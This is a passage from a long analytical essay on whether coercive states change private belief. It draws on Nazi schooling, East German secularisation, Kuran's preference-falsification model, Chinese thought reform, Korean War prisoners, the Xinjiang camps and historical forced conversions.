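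The election results give Voigtländer and Voth a partial answer, because there is no obvious reason for the war to have been worse in places that had voted for anti-Semites in the 1890s. But people who had suffered might have been quicker to blame Jews in towns where their neighbours already did.

Nazi policy also harmed this generation in ways unrelated to the content of lessons. In 1933 the government dismissed Jewish civil servants, including many teachers. *Learning to Participate in Politics* (Akbulut-Yuksel, Okoye and Yuksel, 2017) compared West German regions that had large and small Jewish populations before the dismissals. Where the Jewish population had been larger, Germans who were young at the time got less schooling, earned lower wages, trusted other people less and were less interested in politics. Older people in the same regions showed no such effect, nor did people born in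 the 1960s.

That study shows that the people who sat through Nazi lessons were unusual in other respects, but it did not measure anti-Semitism, and regional differences alone cannot explain a nationwide gap between generations. Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for education, but not for trust.

Soldiers' deaths probably biased the result the other way. Men born in the 1920s had spent longer in the Hitler Youth than anyone born in the 1930s, yet they were no more likely than other Germans to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the keenest young Nazis volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat arm of the SS, and died in large numbers. Two findings support this. Fewer men of that age appear in the survey in places that had seen more anti-Semitic activity, and the share of committed anti-Semites was higher among women born in the 1920s, who did not fight in those units.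 If the explanation is right, the surveys understate how many fanatics the Nazis produced.

About nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not hold the extreme view, which is the most obvious limit on the regime's success. Most of them had spent part of their childhood under a government that gave them almost nothing else to read or hear on the subject. But the surveys took place more than fifty years after that government fell, by which time hostility to Jews had become a public taboo. Some respondents may have hidden their views, and nobody knows what share would have held the extreme view in 1945.

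If schooling was the cause, the Nazis shifted the views of a whole generation slightly and those of a small minority a great deal, and the shift lasted half a century despite official disapproval. That is more than one would expect if such projects always failed, though far short of making a nation of believers.

### How East Germany lost its religion

East Germany's rulers changed a majority. Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020), in *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*, give the religious make-up of the two German states soon after the division and at the end of it:

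| | East, 1950 | East, 1990 | West, 1950 | West, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 80.5% | 24.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| Catholic | 11.0% | 4.6% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| No religion | 7.6% | 69.3% | 3.7% | 11–12% |

Although the East German constitution promised freedom of religion, the ruling party treated the churches as its ideological enemy. It was rarely as violent as the Bolsheviks had been. Instead, it put administrative obstacles in the churches' way, mocked believers in its propaganda, and let it be known that churchgoers could lose their careers or their children's access to education.

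The authorities began with schools. Religious education stopped being a full subject in 1946, and officials then made it so hard for the churches to teach in schools that most moved their classes to their own buildings. Lessons took up the morning, and the party's youth organisations filled much of the rest of the day. Children aged 6 to 14 belonged to the Pioneers, a sort of scout movement with socialist teaching, and then joined the Free German Youth. Membership was voluntary in theory, but children who stayed out faced exclusion and ridicule.

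In 1954 the party set up the *Jugendweihe*, its secular coming-of-age ceremony, to compete directly with Protestant confirmation. Like confirmation, it was held around Easter for children aged 14. They prepared with a year of classes, then pledged allegiance to the state in front of their families and received a book. Afterwards adults addressed them with the formal *Sie*, and many were allowed their first glass of alcohol.

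Few families were interested in the *Jugendweihe* at first. Then in 1958 the party put heavy pressure on parents and children through schools, workplaces and leisure clubs. Officials singled out families who refused, and often kept their children out of university. According to Stolz and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of 14-year-olds had a *Jugendweihe* in 1953, 74 per cent in 1958 and 99 per cent in 1960. Confirmations fell from around 80 per cent in the early 1950s to 33 per cent in 1958. The two figures for 1958 add up to more than 100 per cent, so some families apparently held both ceremonies.

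Most parents who sent their children to the *Jugendweihe* did not go on praying with them at home, so the change went beyond outward compliance. Baptisms fell from 85.8 per cent of births in 1950 to 28.3 per cent in 1970. Adults of all ages also left the churches, in numbers that peaked in the late 1950s. Stolz and colleagues argue that the party's threat worked even on devout parents because a religious upbringing now meant sacrificing a child's prospects.

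After that the decline sustained itself. Children who had never learned to pray or been inside a church had no religion to pass on to their own children, whether or not anyone was still threatening them. In a 1992 survey of Protestants and people without a religion, 32 per cent of East Germans born between 1941 and 1950 had never had a religion, compared with 77 per cent of those born in the 1960s.

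#### Whether private belief went too

In the Soviet Union, many people seem to have hidden their faith and returned to practising it openly after 1991. Most East Germans had no hidden faith to return to. Stolz and colleagues combined surveys from 1992, 2002 and 2012, when nobody was punishing East Germans for believing any more, and left out people who had moved between East and West. Among Protestants and people without a religion, 55 per cent in the East believed in neither God nor any higher power, against 16 per cent in the West.

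Stolz and colleagues then tested whether church membership explained the difference. On a five-point scale of church attendance, westerners scored 0.83 points higher than easterners after adjusting for age, education and other factors. After they also adjusted for whether people belonged to the Protestant church, the gap shrank to 0.07. The result for belief in God was similar. They conclude that over 90 per cent of the difference between East and West arose because people had left the church or never joined it.

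That figure is less impressive than it seems, because people who do not believe in God are more likely to leave a church, so leaving can be a result of unbelief as well as a cause. The surveys count against the idea that many East Germans left the church on paper but stayed religious in private. If many had, East Germans without a religion would have been much more likely to believe in God than the surveys found.

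### The rival explanation: a decline already under way

Religion has been declining across much of Europe for generations. The sociologist David Voas has argued that Western and Central European countries all move from religious to secular at about the same speed and differ only in when they start. The change takes roughly two centuries, including a long middle period in which most people are only vaguely attached to religion. If he is right, East Germany might have become as secular as it did without the party's efforts.

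Stolz and colleagues tested this by using Voas's model to predict how many people in each generation would be religious, vaguely religious or secular. The model classified 91 per cent of West Germans correctly. When they assumed that East Germany had begun to secularise at the same time as the West, the figure there was only 68 per cent, the worst result for any country. Far more East Germans were secular than the model predicted, and fewer were vaguely religious.

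Voas's model fits much better if East Germany is treated as a separate country that began to secularise decades earlier. But church records show no such head start. Until 1945 people left the churches at almost the same rate in East and West, and until 1950 more than 80 per cent of babies in each were baptised. Stolz and colleagues also found that generations who had grown up before Communist rule had become unusually secular. The model does not allow for that, because it assumes that people keep the religion of their youth and that change comes from their children.

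Earlier statistical studies had disagreed about whether East Germans who grew up under Communism differed from those who grew up before it. The sociologist Lois found no significant difference, but Hardy, Skirbekk and Stonawski, in *The Religiously Unaffiliated in Germany, 1949–2013*, found one. Even if Lois were right, the party could still be responsible, because pressure that drove parents out of the church along with their children would leave the two generations looking much the same.

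The rival explanation is harder to dismiss in a weaker form, that earlier secularisation helped the party's campaign to work. The East was slightly less religious than the West before 1949, even among Protestants. Socialists hostile to the churches had been strong there since the late nineteenth century, and the Nazis had already put the churches under pressure. A family that had its children baptised mainly out of habit would stop more easily than a devout one.

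The emigration that worried Becker and colleagues is another possible source of error. Stolz and colleagues calculated its largest possible effect. If all 3.4 million people who left between 1949 and 1961 had belonged to a church, emigration would have raised the share of people without a religion by 1.7 percentage points. The actual rise over those years was 17.6 points, so emigration can explain little of the fall in membership. The calculation is weaker evidence about devotion, since the families who left may have been the ones who kept a parish going.

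Guigo-Patzelt, in *Studies on atheism in the German Democratic Republic*, notes that the main causes of East Germany's secularisation are still in dispute. But confirmations more than halved within a few years, and fell most steeply in the year when the pressure was greatest. Slow social change does not usually produce that pattern. Stolz and colleagues claim only that the state accelerated secularisation. If western Germans eventually become just as secular, the party will have sped up the change in East Germany without affecting how secular it eventually became.

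### After the Wall came down

After the East German state ended, families could baptise their children without harming the children's prospects. Baptisms rose a little, but only for a time. More people left the churches just after 1990 than at any point under Communism, mainly to avoid the church tax that came with reunification. Many families kept holding the *Jugendweihe*, without the pledge to the state, even though university places no longer depended on it.

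*Towards a Society of Stable Nones* (2022) draws on telephone interviews with 901 East Germans in early 2021. It uses "stable nones" to mean people who grew up without a religion and still have none, and predicts that they will soon be the majority in East Germany. When neither parent had belonged to a church, 99 per cent of the children had no religion as adults, whereas just under half of the children whose parents had both belonged were still members.

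A rough calculation shows what those rates mean for the churches. Suppose that 30 per cent of a generation belong to a church and that members only marry each other, which is the best case for passing on a religion. About 49 per cent of their children will be members, along with 1 per cent of everyone else's:

0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

After one more generation, the share would fall to about 8 per cent, even without party pressure or penalties. The real decline may be slower, because some of the people interviewed in 2021 had left the church under Communist pressure that their children never faced.

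Most of these people seem to be indifferent to religion rather than opposed to it. The party had wanted convinced atheists who believed in science and socialism. Earlier research cited in *Towards a Society of Stable Nones* classed nearly 60 per cent of East Germans outside the churches as "fully distanced atheists", who kept away from religion of every kind. They could do that without believing anything the party taught. This distance was probably easier to bring about than conviction, because parents only had to stop passing on religion.

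### Why the neighbours stayed religious

Communists also ran Poland, Romania and Bulgaria for about forty years and tried to make them secular, with much less success. Anyone who cites East Germany to show what a determined state can do has to explain why the governments of these three countries could not do the same.

Stolz and colleagues offer four tentative reasons. First, East Germany was mostly Protestant, and Protestants on average practise less and identify less strongly with their church than Catholics do. Second, its rulers worked more systematically than their neighbours, and a stronger economy made their repression easier to justify. They pushed the churches back gradually, without creating martyrs, while the Polish authorities were clumsier and provoked resistance. Third, the churches in Poland could present themselves as guardians of the nation, but after Hitler no German church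 could gain much by appealing to national pride. Fourth, prolonged pressure under the Nazis had already weakened the East German churches, so they may have given way more easily.

All four reasons are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known, and one country is not enough to show which of them mattered. Estonia gives some support to the first. It was also largely Lutheran, had a Soviet coming-of-age festival much like the *Jugendweihe*, and is now among the least religious countries in Europe. But the Czech Republic is also among the least religious, and most of its churchgoers were Catholic.

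## Whether re-education and propaganda change belief or only behaviour

The Communist governments of Romania and Bulgaria never persuaded most of their people to give up religion, but until 1989 few people defied them openly. Both systems then collapsed within months, and Romania's ruler fled his capital less than a week after the first protests.

When people stop professing the values a state or religion taught them, the pessimistic explanation is that they had been pretending all along and stopped when it became safe. Another is that some had believed what they said, and then either changed their minds or began pretending to hold the opposite views. Anyone judging whether such a project succeeded first has to settle what public conformity shows about belief.

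### Why regimes that look secure fall suddenly

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained sudden revolutions by preference falsification, in which people hide their real political views under social pressure. He presented the paper at a conference in March 1988, before the collapse of Communism, to which he later applied the theory. His cases were France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he went into exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told his close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive.

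In Kuran's model, each person chooses whether to publicly back the government or the opposition. Nobody expects to decide the outcome alone, so people weigh only how the choice affects them. They consider their reputation, since joining a side brings greater rewards when it has more supporters. They also consider their integrity, since they dislike saying what they don't believe, and dislike it more the further it is from their real view.

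A simple version shows how the two combine. Let *x* be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people who already back it openly. If reputation and integrity count equally, backing the opposition is worth *S* + *x*, and backing the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person changes sides when the first sum is larger, which works out as:

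*S* > 1 − *x*.

Someone whose *x* is 0.8 therefore has a threshold of 20 per cent, meaning she will join once more than that share of the population has. If the police make dissent more dangerous, taking 0.4 off the value of opposing, everyone's threshold rises by 20 percentage points. Then even if everyone detested the government completely, with an *x* of 1, nobody would speak out, because each person would be waiting for a fifth of the others to go first.

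People differ in how many others must stop complying before they will stop too, and the spread of these thresholds can matter more than the average. For example, ten neighbours might all be expected to hang out the ruling party's flag on a public holiday, and each will leave it indoors if enough of the others already have.

| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
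| Threshold last year | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold this year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Last year the first neighbour left his flag indoors, but everyone else needed to see at least two bare windows before doing the same, so nine flags went up. The second neighbour has since retired and no longer has a job to lose, so she now needs to see only one bare window. She follows the first neighbour, which makes two bare windows. That is enough for the third neighbour, and so on down the street until no flags are left.

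A researcher who had somehow measured everyone's threshold would have seen the average fall from 4.6 to 4.5 and probably predicted another quiet holiday. A street where all ten residents had a threshold of one would be even more misleading, because all ten flags would be out while every resident was on the point of rebelling.

But the tenth neighbour may have liked the party and taken in his flag only when it was the last one flying, perhaps because he was now afraid of the other nine. Kuran noted that many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah's defeat became more likely, while others held out at great risk even after he had fallen. Kuran's explanation is that the holdouts had the strongest private attachment to the Shah, so they would have found it hardest to pretend. If so, we cannot tell from the crowds of 1989 how many people had believed in Communism in 1988, since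 some of the marchers were presumably former believers who had seen that the regimes were likely to fall.

The theory also has trouble making predictions. Nobody can see thresholds in advance, so it can explain a regime's survival as easily as its collapse. Kuran would hardly object, because he set out to explain why revolutions surprise people. But this limitation means that evidence about private belief has to come from other sources, such as interviews with people who are no longer under pressure to conform.

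### Thought reform in China

People who only have to hang out a flag can keep their opinions to themselves. The Chinese Communists tried to prevent this by making people describe their private thoughts to a group, which then criticised them. Western newspapers called this "brainwashing", a journalist's translation of a Chinese colloquialism. The party's own term is usually translated as "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton identified two basic elements: confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past and present "evil", and re-education, which was supposed to remake them as Communists. Mao compared the process to an appendicitis operation meant to save the patient.

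In 1951 the party applied the method to the country's intellectuals. The education ministry gathered 3,000 leading professors and administrators from the Peking and Tientsin area, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, lectured them for five hours on how to reform themselves. One attendee reported that Zhou criticised his own social connections as an example. Study groups followed in universities across China, and newspapers printed their confessions. These followed a formula in which a scholar denounced his past, described how he was changing under the party's guidance, then listed his remaining faults and promised to work on them. One law professor addressed a hall of undergraduates as "fellow students" and pledged to be their pupil.

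The most concentrated form of re-education took place in "revolutionary universities", which kept students in closed surroundings for a course that usually lasted six months. Prisons used a harsher version. The authorities arrested a small number of Westerners, mostly in 1951, accused them of spying on flimsy or invented evidence, and held them for one to five years.

In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker concluded that the greatest psychological pressure on these prisoners came from sharing a cell with people committed to reforming them. When a man rolled out of his allotted sleeping space, his cellmates accused him of selfishness and demanded that he trace the fault to his class background. One former prisoner said isolation would have been heaven. Guards also put handcuffs and ankle chains on some prisoners who refused to confess.

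Even this did not stop people pretending. Former prisoners told Schein and his colleagues that everyone in the cell had been playing a part, and one man remembered only one honest private conversation in three and a half years. Pretending could still affect what a prisoner thought of himself. One prisoner invented an organisation and confessed to spying for it, because his captors had told him that a confession would get him released. They kept him in prison, and he began to lose faith in himself for having lied and given in. Schein and his colleagues thought this kind of guilt made some prisoners more willing to accept the captors' version of their lives. If they are right, outward compliance can be a step towards belief, a possibility the pessimistic reading tends to leave out.

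### What the former prisoners believed

Some Westerners sounded like converts when they left Chinese prisons. They told reporters in Hong Kong that they really had been spies, that they deserved their sentences and that the Chinese had treated them leniently.

Lifton interviewed 25 of the released Westerners, more than half of them missionaries, in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He typically met them within days of their release and spent 15 to 20 hours with each. Three or four years later he visited many of them in Europe and America, and by then most of the 25 were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. He judged only one of them, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, to be a truly successful convert, and he knew of only one or two others among the scores of former prisoners he had heard about.

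Lifton thought that the rest had been affected too. Many still felt fear and guilt, and some said that the ordeal had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people. He believed that thought reform had left unconscious influences in nearly all of them. Such influences are much harder to check for than a change of political opinion, because a psychiatrist who expects to find them can see them in a patient's denials as easily as in his admissions.

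Schein and colleagues interviewed fifteen Americans, some three to five years after their release, and sorted former prisoners by how far they had changed. A very few had confessed to nothing. Others had signed confessions they knew to be false and came home furious with the people who had extracted them. A small number returned full of Communist slogans but began to doubt them within a few weeks to a year, once they could check what they had been told. This fits what Kelman called identification, where a belief depends on a relationship and weakens when the relationship ends.

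In another very small group, the change lasted. These people had become uneasy about money and ambition. Some avoided old friends who now seemed frivolous, and even the thought of buying a house could trouble them. They openly criticized American politics, but none had transferred his basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. Schein and colleagues considered them somewhat left-wing, though no more so than many Americans who had never been imprisoned in China.

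The prisoners who changed most tended to be between 25 and 35, without a firm commitment to any cause, and held in a well-run prison. A calm interrogator who spoke of leniency seemed to have more effect than one who shouted, and a prisoner who had seen the Communists commit even one act of brutality might never believe anything they told him. Schein and colleagues offer these as hypotheses, and their sample can't support firmer conclusions, since it was only fifteen people, each chosen for having either clearly changed or clearly resisted.

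The low number of converts may be an undercount. The prisoners went home to countries where they could lose friends and jobs for sympathizing with Communism, particularly America in the 1950s, so some may have hidden whatever they still believed, just as prisoners could feign belief in captivity.

They were also hard to convert because they were foreigners who expected to leave China one day. Some barely spoke Chinese, which protected them from much of the cell's criticism. A young Chinese teacher had no other country to go home to. Lifton also interviewed 15 Chinese, but all were living in Hong Kong, most as refugees, and he called them "thought reform failures". In early sessions they tended to give him anti-Communist clichés, and it took weeks or months for them to describe how torn they had felt. Nobody interviewed a comparable group of Chinese who had stayed and could speak freely, so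 the studies provide little evidence of how well thought reform worked on its main targets.

### The soldiers who refused to go home

The best-known supposed converts were American soldiers captured in the Korean War. When the fighting ended in 1953, 21 of them refused to return to the United States. Korean War Educator, a website on the war's history, gives the number of American prisoners who did return as 4,418. Of those who lived to make the choice, the refusers were therefore:

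21 ÷ (4,418 + 21) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

The Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice* mentions reports of 18 and of 23 American refusals. These slightly different counts would not change the conclusion.

Even half a per cent probably overstates how many were converted. According to Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War*, all but two of the 21 had gone home by the 1960s. Clarence Adams, one of the Black soldiers among them, later said that he and the others had wanted to escape the racism they had met in America and in the army, a motive he could have had without his captors' influence.

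Far more prisoners had collaborated in some way, for instance by making propaganda broadcasts. Schein, who had interviewed returning soldiers as an army psychologist, concluded that most of this collaboration involved no change of ideology. The Chinese had been good at breaking up the social ties among prisoners, which made them easier to control, but their lessons had persuaded few prisoners.

Refusals were much more common among prisoners on the other side. *Introduction for The Hijacked War* reports that 14,342 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan and 7,110 returned to China, so two-thirds turned down the country whose government had been trying to remould its citizens. This does not show that thought reform failed, because many of them had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists took them over. Anti-Communist prisoners also ran some of the camps and used violence against men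 who wanted to go home. A prisoner's choice of country is therefore not a reliable guide to his beliefs, whichever country he picks.

### Propaganda as a display of power

Governments put great effort into propaganda that many of their citizens mock, which is strange if they mean it to persuade. One explanation is that the propaganda shows people how powerful the government is, even if they don't believe its claims.

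Under Hafez al-Assad, Syrian officials praised the president in terms that nobody could take seriously, even calling him the country's leading pharmacist, and citizens had to act as if they agreed. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen argued that anyone who joined in, or watched others join in, could see that the government was able to make people say ridiculous things.

Haifeng Huang (2015) developed a similar theory of Chinese propaganda, which he calls signalling. One of his examples is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the evening news on state television. Viewers have long ridiculed its stiff style, and the broadcaster has ignored repeated calls to modernise it. Huang argues that a government demonstrates its strength when it can keep such a programme on air regardless of what people think.

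To test the theory, Huang used survey data on Chinese college students, who have to take courses in ideological and political education. If the courses persuaded students, those with more exposure to them should have been happier with China's system of government. They were not, but they were more likely to think the regime was good at keeping social control and less willing to take part in political dissent.

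The first of these results is fairly convincing, because frightened students would have tended to exaggerate their satisfaction. The other results are more doubtful. A student who already thought the state was strong may have paid closer attention in class, or may have been less willing to tell a stranger that he would join a protest.

An experiment can address the first of these doubts by randomly assigning who sees the propaganda. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports a later experiment of this kind, which Huang ran using messages from a real government campaign. Crude, heavy-handed messages could worsen people's opinion of the regime while also making them less willing to protest. In Kuran's model, such propaganda makes dissent riskier while pushing private preferences towards the opposition. A government that relies on it may become more stable for now but more vulnerable to sudden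 collapse if its power to punish weakens.

The display theory does not explain all propaganda. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe a shift towards political messages embedded in films, songs, video clips and games. A government that only wanted to show its strength would not need to make its propaganda entertaining. Zhang and Liu say it is still unclear how well these softer forms persuade people.

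Short experiments may also miss the effect of hearing the same thing for years. Shen and Shuyan Huang's *Framing Foreign Aid* showed Chinese respondents various arguments for their country's foreign aid and found no average effect on their opinions. Support was already high, and the paper suggests that long exposure to state propaganda had left little room for one more message to matter. That may be so, but the result would have been the same if people agreed with the policy for their own reasons or thought agreement was the safe answer. The effects of Nazi schooling are better evidence that years of repetition can change belief, because they showed up long after the regime had ended.

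### The Xinjiang camps

From 2017, the Chinese government put large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang into what it called Vocational Education and Training Centres. It says separatists, terrorists and extremists carried out thousands of attacks in the region between 1990 and 2016. According to ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*, the centres were meant for "deradicalization and re-education". In a 2019 white paper, the government described a curriculum of Mandarin, law, job skills and deradicalisation, and said the centres fully respected the trainees' rights.

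By contrast, the UN human rights office found that people did not enter the centres voluntarily and could not leave when they chose (OHCHR 2022). Its assessment, published on 31 August 2022, drew on official Chinese documents and interviews, including some with 26 former detainees. The office thought it reasonable to conclude that large-scale arbitrary detention had occurred in the centres, at least from 2017 to 2019 (The Diplomat 2022). Two-thirds of the 26 former detainees described mistreatment, including beatings with electric batons. Most had spent between two and eighteen months inside. The Chinese government denies mistreating anyone.

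None of this shows what the detainees came to believe. The government says that all the trainees have "graduated" and that the centres have closed, but OHCHR could not confirm either claim. The UN asked for unrestricted access in September 2018, and ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* says that three years later the High Commissioner had no progress to report. Even if everyone did graduate, that would show only that officials were satisfied. Detainees had a strong reason to seem reformed, because they did not know how long they would be held and officials judged them against criteria that nobody had defined for them.

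Like Lifton's refugees, the former detainees who talk to the UN are not a fair sample, because they probably include few people whom the lessons persuaded. Former detainees still in Xinjiang cannot safely tell a researcher that the programme failed, so outsiders have no way to know whether any who say it worked are sincere.

### Telling belief from fear

Agreement is poor evidence of belief when disagreement is dangerous. Researchers learn more from people who say or do something that puts them at risk, such as the Soviet adults who said in the 1937 census that they believed in God, or the Shah's last supporters.

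The most useful evidence about a re-education programme would be how former inmates behave once they no longer fear the government that held them. Those who conformed out of fear should soon stop, while those who internalised the new values should keep acting on them even when it disadvantages them. Beliefs that depended on the group may take months to fade, so researchers would have to check on former inmates more than once. They would also need to compare them with similar people who were never detained, since some inmates may have agreed with the government from the start.

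A researcher in Xinjiang might ask whether parents who had been through the centres were less likely to teach their children to pray at home than neighbours who had never been sent there. The comparison would be evidence about belief only if neither group feared being sent to a centre for teaching prayers. OHCHR noted that the legal framework behind the centres was still in place and that the authorities could use it again at any time. A parent who has stopped teaching prayers may have lost her faith, or she may be afraid that her child will repeat them at school.

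## Whether forced religious conversion becomes sincere over generations

If children never learn the old religion, it may matter little after a generation or two whether their parents gave it up out of fear or conviction. Forced mass conversions are the best test of this, because historians can follow some of them for more than a thousand years. But little evidence of private belief survives from that long ago. Historians have no surveys of what Saxon farmers believed in 850, for example, so they have to rely on laws, tax receipts, church buildings and the writings of monks.

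### The Saxons

In 772 Charlemagne, king of the Franks, marched into Saxony, in what is now northern Germany, and destroyed the Irminsul, a sacred tree or column that was supposed to hold up the heavens. He took hostages and left, but had to keep returning for the next thirty years. Rembold (2017), in *Quasi una gens*, describes how more and more Saxons submitted, accepted baptism and gave hostages, though revolts kept breaking out. After a revolt in 782, Charlemagne reportedly had 4,500 Saxons killed at Verden, but one historian has argued that a copyist wrote *decollare* (to behead) where the original had *delocare* (to deport).

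Charlemagne also issued a law code for the Saxons that condemned to death anyone who continued pagan practices, according to Macmillan's *Capitulary for Saxony*. The best-known rebel leader, Widukind, accepted baptism in 785, but the Saxons revolted almost every year from 792 to 799, according to medieval.eu. Alcuin, a scholar who advised Charlemagne, objected to forced conversion and to making new Christians pay church taxes. In 797 Charlemagne issued a milder code that replaced many of the death penalties with fines. The Saxons accepted peace in 804 on condition that they give up their old religion.

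Within about two generations of their forced conversion, Saxon nobles were founding monasteries and Saxon authors were writing lives of the saints. One bishop founded a convent for his sister, and a poet retold the four Gospels in Saxon verse.

Historians have often assumed that paganism survived beneath the Saxons' outward Christianity, and some have seen it as a cause of the Stellinga revolt, a peasant rising of 841–843. Rembold finds almost no contemporary evidence of surviving paganism. The few writers who accused Saxons of paganism were trying to discredit a political rival or show off the power of a saint's relics. Nearly everyone else regarded the Saxons as Christians, including authors who scolded them for their sins.

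She admits that those authors had motives too. They were also all Christians and may have known little about what people did in remote farmhouses. But clergy looking for sins to correct would probably have complained about widespread pagan worship if they had known of it. Forced conversion therefore seems to have succeeded among the Saxons, or at least among their nobles, whose beliefs are the best documented.

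### Egypt's poll tax

Egypt's Arab rulers relied more on taxation. When they conquered the country in 641, most Egyptians were Copts, members of Egypt's own Christian church. The rulers charged every free adult Coptic man an annual poll tax, which he could escape by becoming a Muslim. According to Broadstreet's *Identity Taxation*, a convert had to declare his faith before the Arab authorities, take an Arabic name and become the client of an Arab patron. By 1200 most of the country was Muslim.

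The economist Mohamed Saleh has tried to find out who converted. In his model, a Copt weighs the tax against his attachment to his religion, including the contempt he can expect from his neighbours if he leaves it. A simplified version treats that attachment as the share of his income, *r*, that he would give up to remain a Copt. If *t* is the tax and *y* his income, he converts when:

*t* ÷ *y* > *r*.

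From about 750 the tax was charged at one, two or four dinars. A labourer who earned 12 dinars a year and paid one would lose about 8 per cent of his income, while a senior scribe who earned 100 and paid four would lose 4 per cent. If each was willing to give up at most 6 per cent of his income to stay a Copt, only the labourer would convert. The model therefore predicts that the remaining Copts will be richer on average than the converts, although a very devout labourer may stay and an indifferent scribe may leave.

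The remaining Copts were better off than the Muslims. Saleh collected the occupations of 402 people from papyri written between 641 and 969, and guessed their religion from their names. About 22 per cent of the Copts had white-collar jobs, against 15 per cent of the Muslims. In samples from the censuses of 1848 and 1868, half of the Coptic men were white-collar workers or artisans, compared with a fifth of the Muslim men.

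Saleh also compared districts and found that the share of Copts in the nineteenth century was about 16 percentage points lower where the early poll tax had been above average. But tax records survive from only four of the 42 districts of early Islamic Egypt. Three were in the north and had similar taxes, and the fourth, in the south, paid about 25 per cent less. Anything else that set the southern district apart could have produced the same difference. He got similar results when he replaced the tax with Arab settlement, which he could observe in every district.

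Other historians put more weight on the crushing of Coptic tax revolts, on persecution between 1250 and 1517, or on the appeal of Islam itself. Saleh accepts that the tax was not the only cause, but argues that these explanations do not show why poorer Copts in particular converted. How far the tax was an attempt to remake people's values is also debatable, since the government lost revenue with every convert. Around 750 it began charging converts the higher land tax that Christians paid.

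None of this measures belief. But if Saleh is right, many Egyptian families became Muslim to avoid a poll tax that took a modest part of their income, and few people would call their descendants insincere. Those descendants could not easily leave Islam. Apostasy carried the death penalty, the children of a Muslim man were legally Muslim, and a Muslim woman could marry only a Muslim. When the government abolished the poll tax in 1856, non-Muslims made up about 7 per cent of the population, and their share was about the same in 1897. By then the ancestors of most Muslims had converted at least six centuries earlier, so it would have been strange if many had returned to their ancestors' earlier religion.

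### The Moriscos

Spain had much less success with its Muslims, although it began gently. When Granada, the last Muslim kingdom in Spain, agreed to surrender in November 1491, the terms allowed its people to keep their religion and most of their own law. Bernabé-Pons, in *Expulsion of the Muslims from Spain*, recounts how the friar Hernando de Talavera tried to persuade scholars and leading families to convert. He got few quick results, and in 1499 Cardinal Cisneros replaced him and began to use coercion. Granada's Muslims rebelled. After the army defeated them in 1501, the authorities declared the surrender terms broken and Cisneros made baptism compulsory.

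In February 1502 the crown ordered all the Muslims of Castile to convert or leave. Leaving was nearly impossible, because they had to sail from the ports of Biscay, on the north coast, and could not take children under 14. In 1525 Charles V gave the Muslims of Aragon, Valencia and Catalonia the same choice, and one month to leave through La Coruña, in the far north-west. From 1526, Spain officially had no Muslims, only "Moriscos", its name for the converts and their descendants.

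Many Muslims forced to convert in Spain went on practising Islam at home. Spain Then and Now describes people who washed off the consecrated oil after a baptism and then held their own naming ceremony. A legal opinion dated 1504, supposedly from a mufti in Oran, allowed them to profess Christianity while keeping Islam in their hearts. Rubiera Mata (2004) doubts its authenticity. So many people were fleeing Granada that the Christian authorities, who did not want an empty kingdom, might have welcomed such advice.

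The church sent the Moriscos poorly trained priests and little money. Along with Islam, the crown banned the Moriscos' way of life, including Arabic names, bathhouses, certain clothes and dances, and the Arabic language, even for people who spoke no other. For decades the Moriscos of Granada paid large sums to have the bans postponed. In 1566 Philip II insisted on enforcing them, and two years later Granada rebelled again. More than sixty years after the baptisms, the rebels chose their own king and openly declared themselves Muslims.

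Converts gained little by being sincere, because "purity of blood" rules kept anyone with Jewish or Muslim ancestors out of various professions, universities and offices. The grandson of a devout Morisco might still be turned away.

In Castile, by contrast, the Moriscos spoke Spanish and knew little about Islam, and in some parts the religion had almost disappeared. In 1570 Philip scattered the defeated Granadans among them, and Islamic books in Arabic then appeared in places where nobody had spoken the language for a long time. The government may have undone a conversion that was already working. But Castile's Muslims had lived under Christian kings for centuries before 1502, so forced baptism may have contributed little to the Moriscos' ignorance of Islam.

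Philip III began expelling the Moriscos in 1609, starting with Valencia, where more than 100,000 people left within a few months. Most historians put the total expelled or dead at 275,000 to 300,000.

Spain's expulsion of the Moriscos is a poor measure of what they believed, although it is usually cited as proof that their conversion failed. The king ordered it when he was about to sign an unpopular truce in Flanders, and his chief minister wanted him to look like a firm defender of the church. Some local officials protested that their Moriscos were good Christians, some Moriscos went to court to stay, and others secretly returned after being deported. We can't tell how many of these Moriscos were believers and how many simply wanted to live at home.

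### Japan's hidden Christians

Catholic missionaries reached Japan in the sixteenth century and won many converts. Some probably accepted baptism because their lord had been baptized and expected it of them. In the early seventeenth century, Japan's rulers banned Christianity. The Church Times describes officials crucifying or beheading Christians, and boiling some alive in sulphur springs. Families had to register at Buddhist temples.

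In March 1865 Bernard Petitjean, a French priest in Nagasaki, wrote that some Japanese visitors had asked him where the statue of the Virgin Mary was. He realised that they were descendants of the old Christians. A text from Japan's ministry for transport and tourism says the discovery amazed Europeans, who had assumed that the repression had wiped the community out.

The hidden Christians had managed for over two centuries without a priest. Although laypeople were not allowed to say Mass, anyone could baptise a child, and parents kept doing so secretly at home. Believers carved Mary to look like a Buddhist figure and passed down prayers by heart, often without fully understanding the words.

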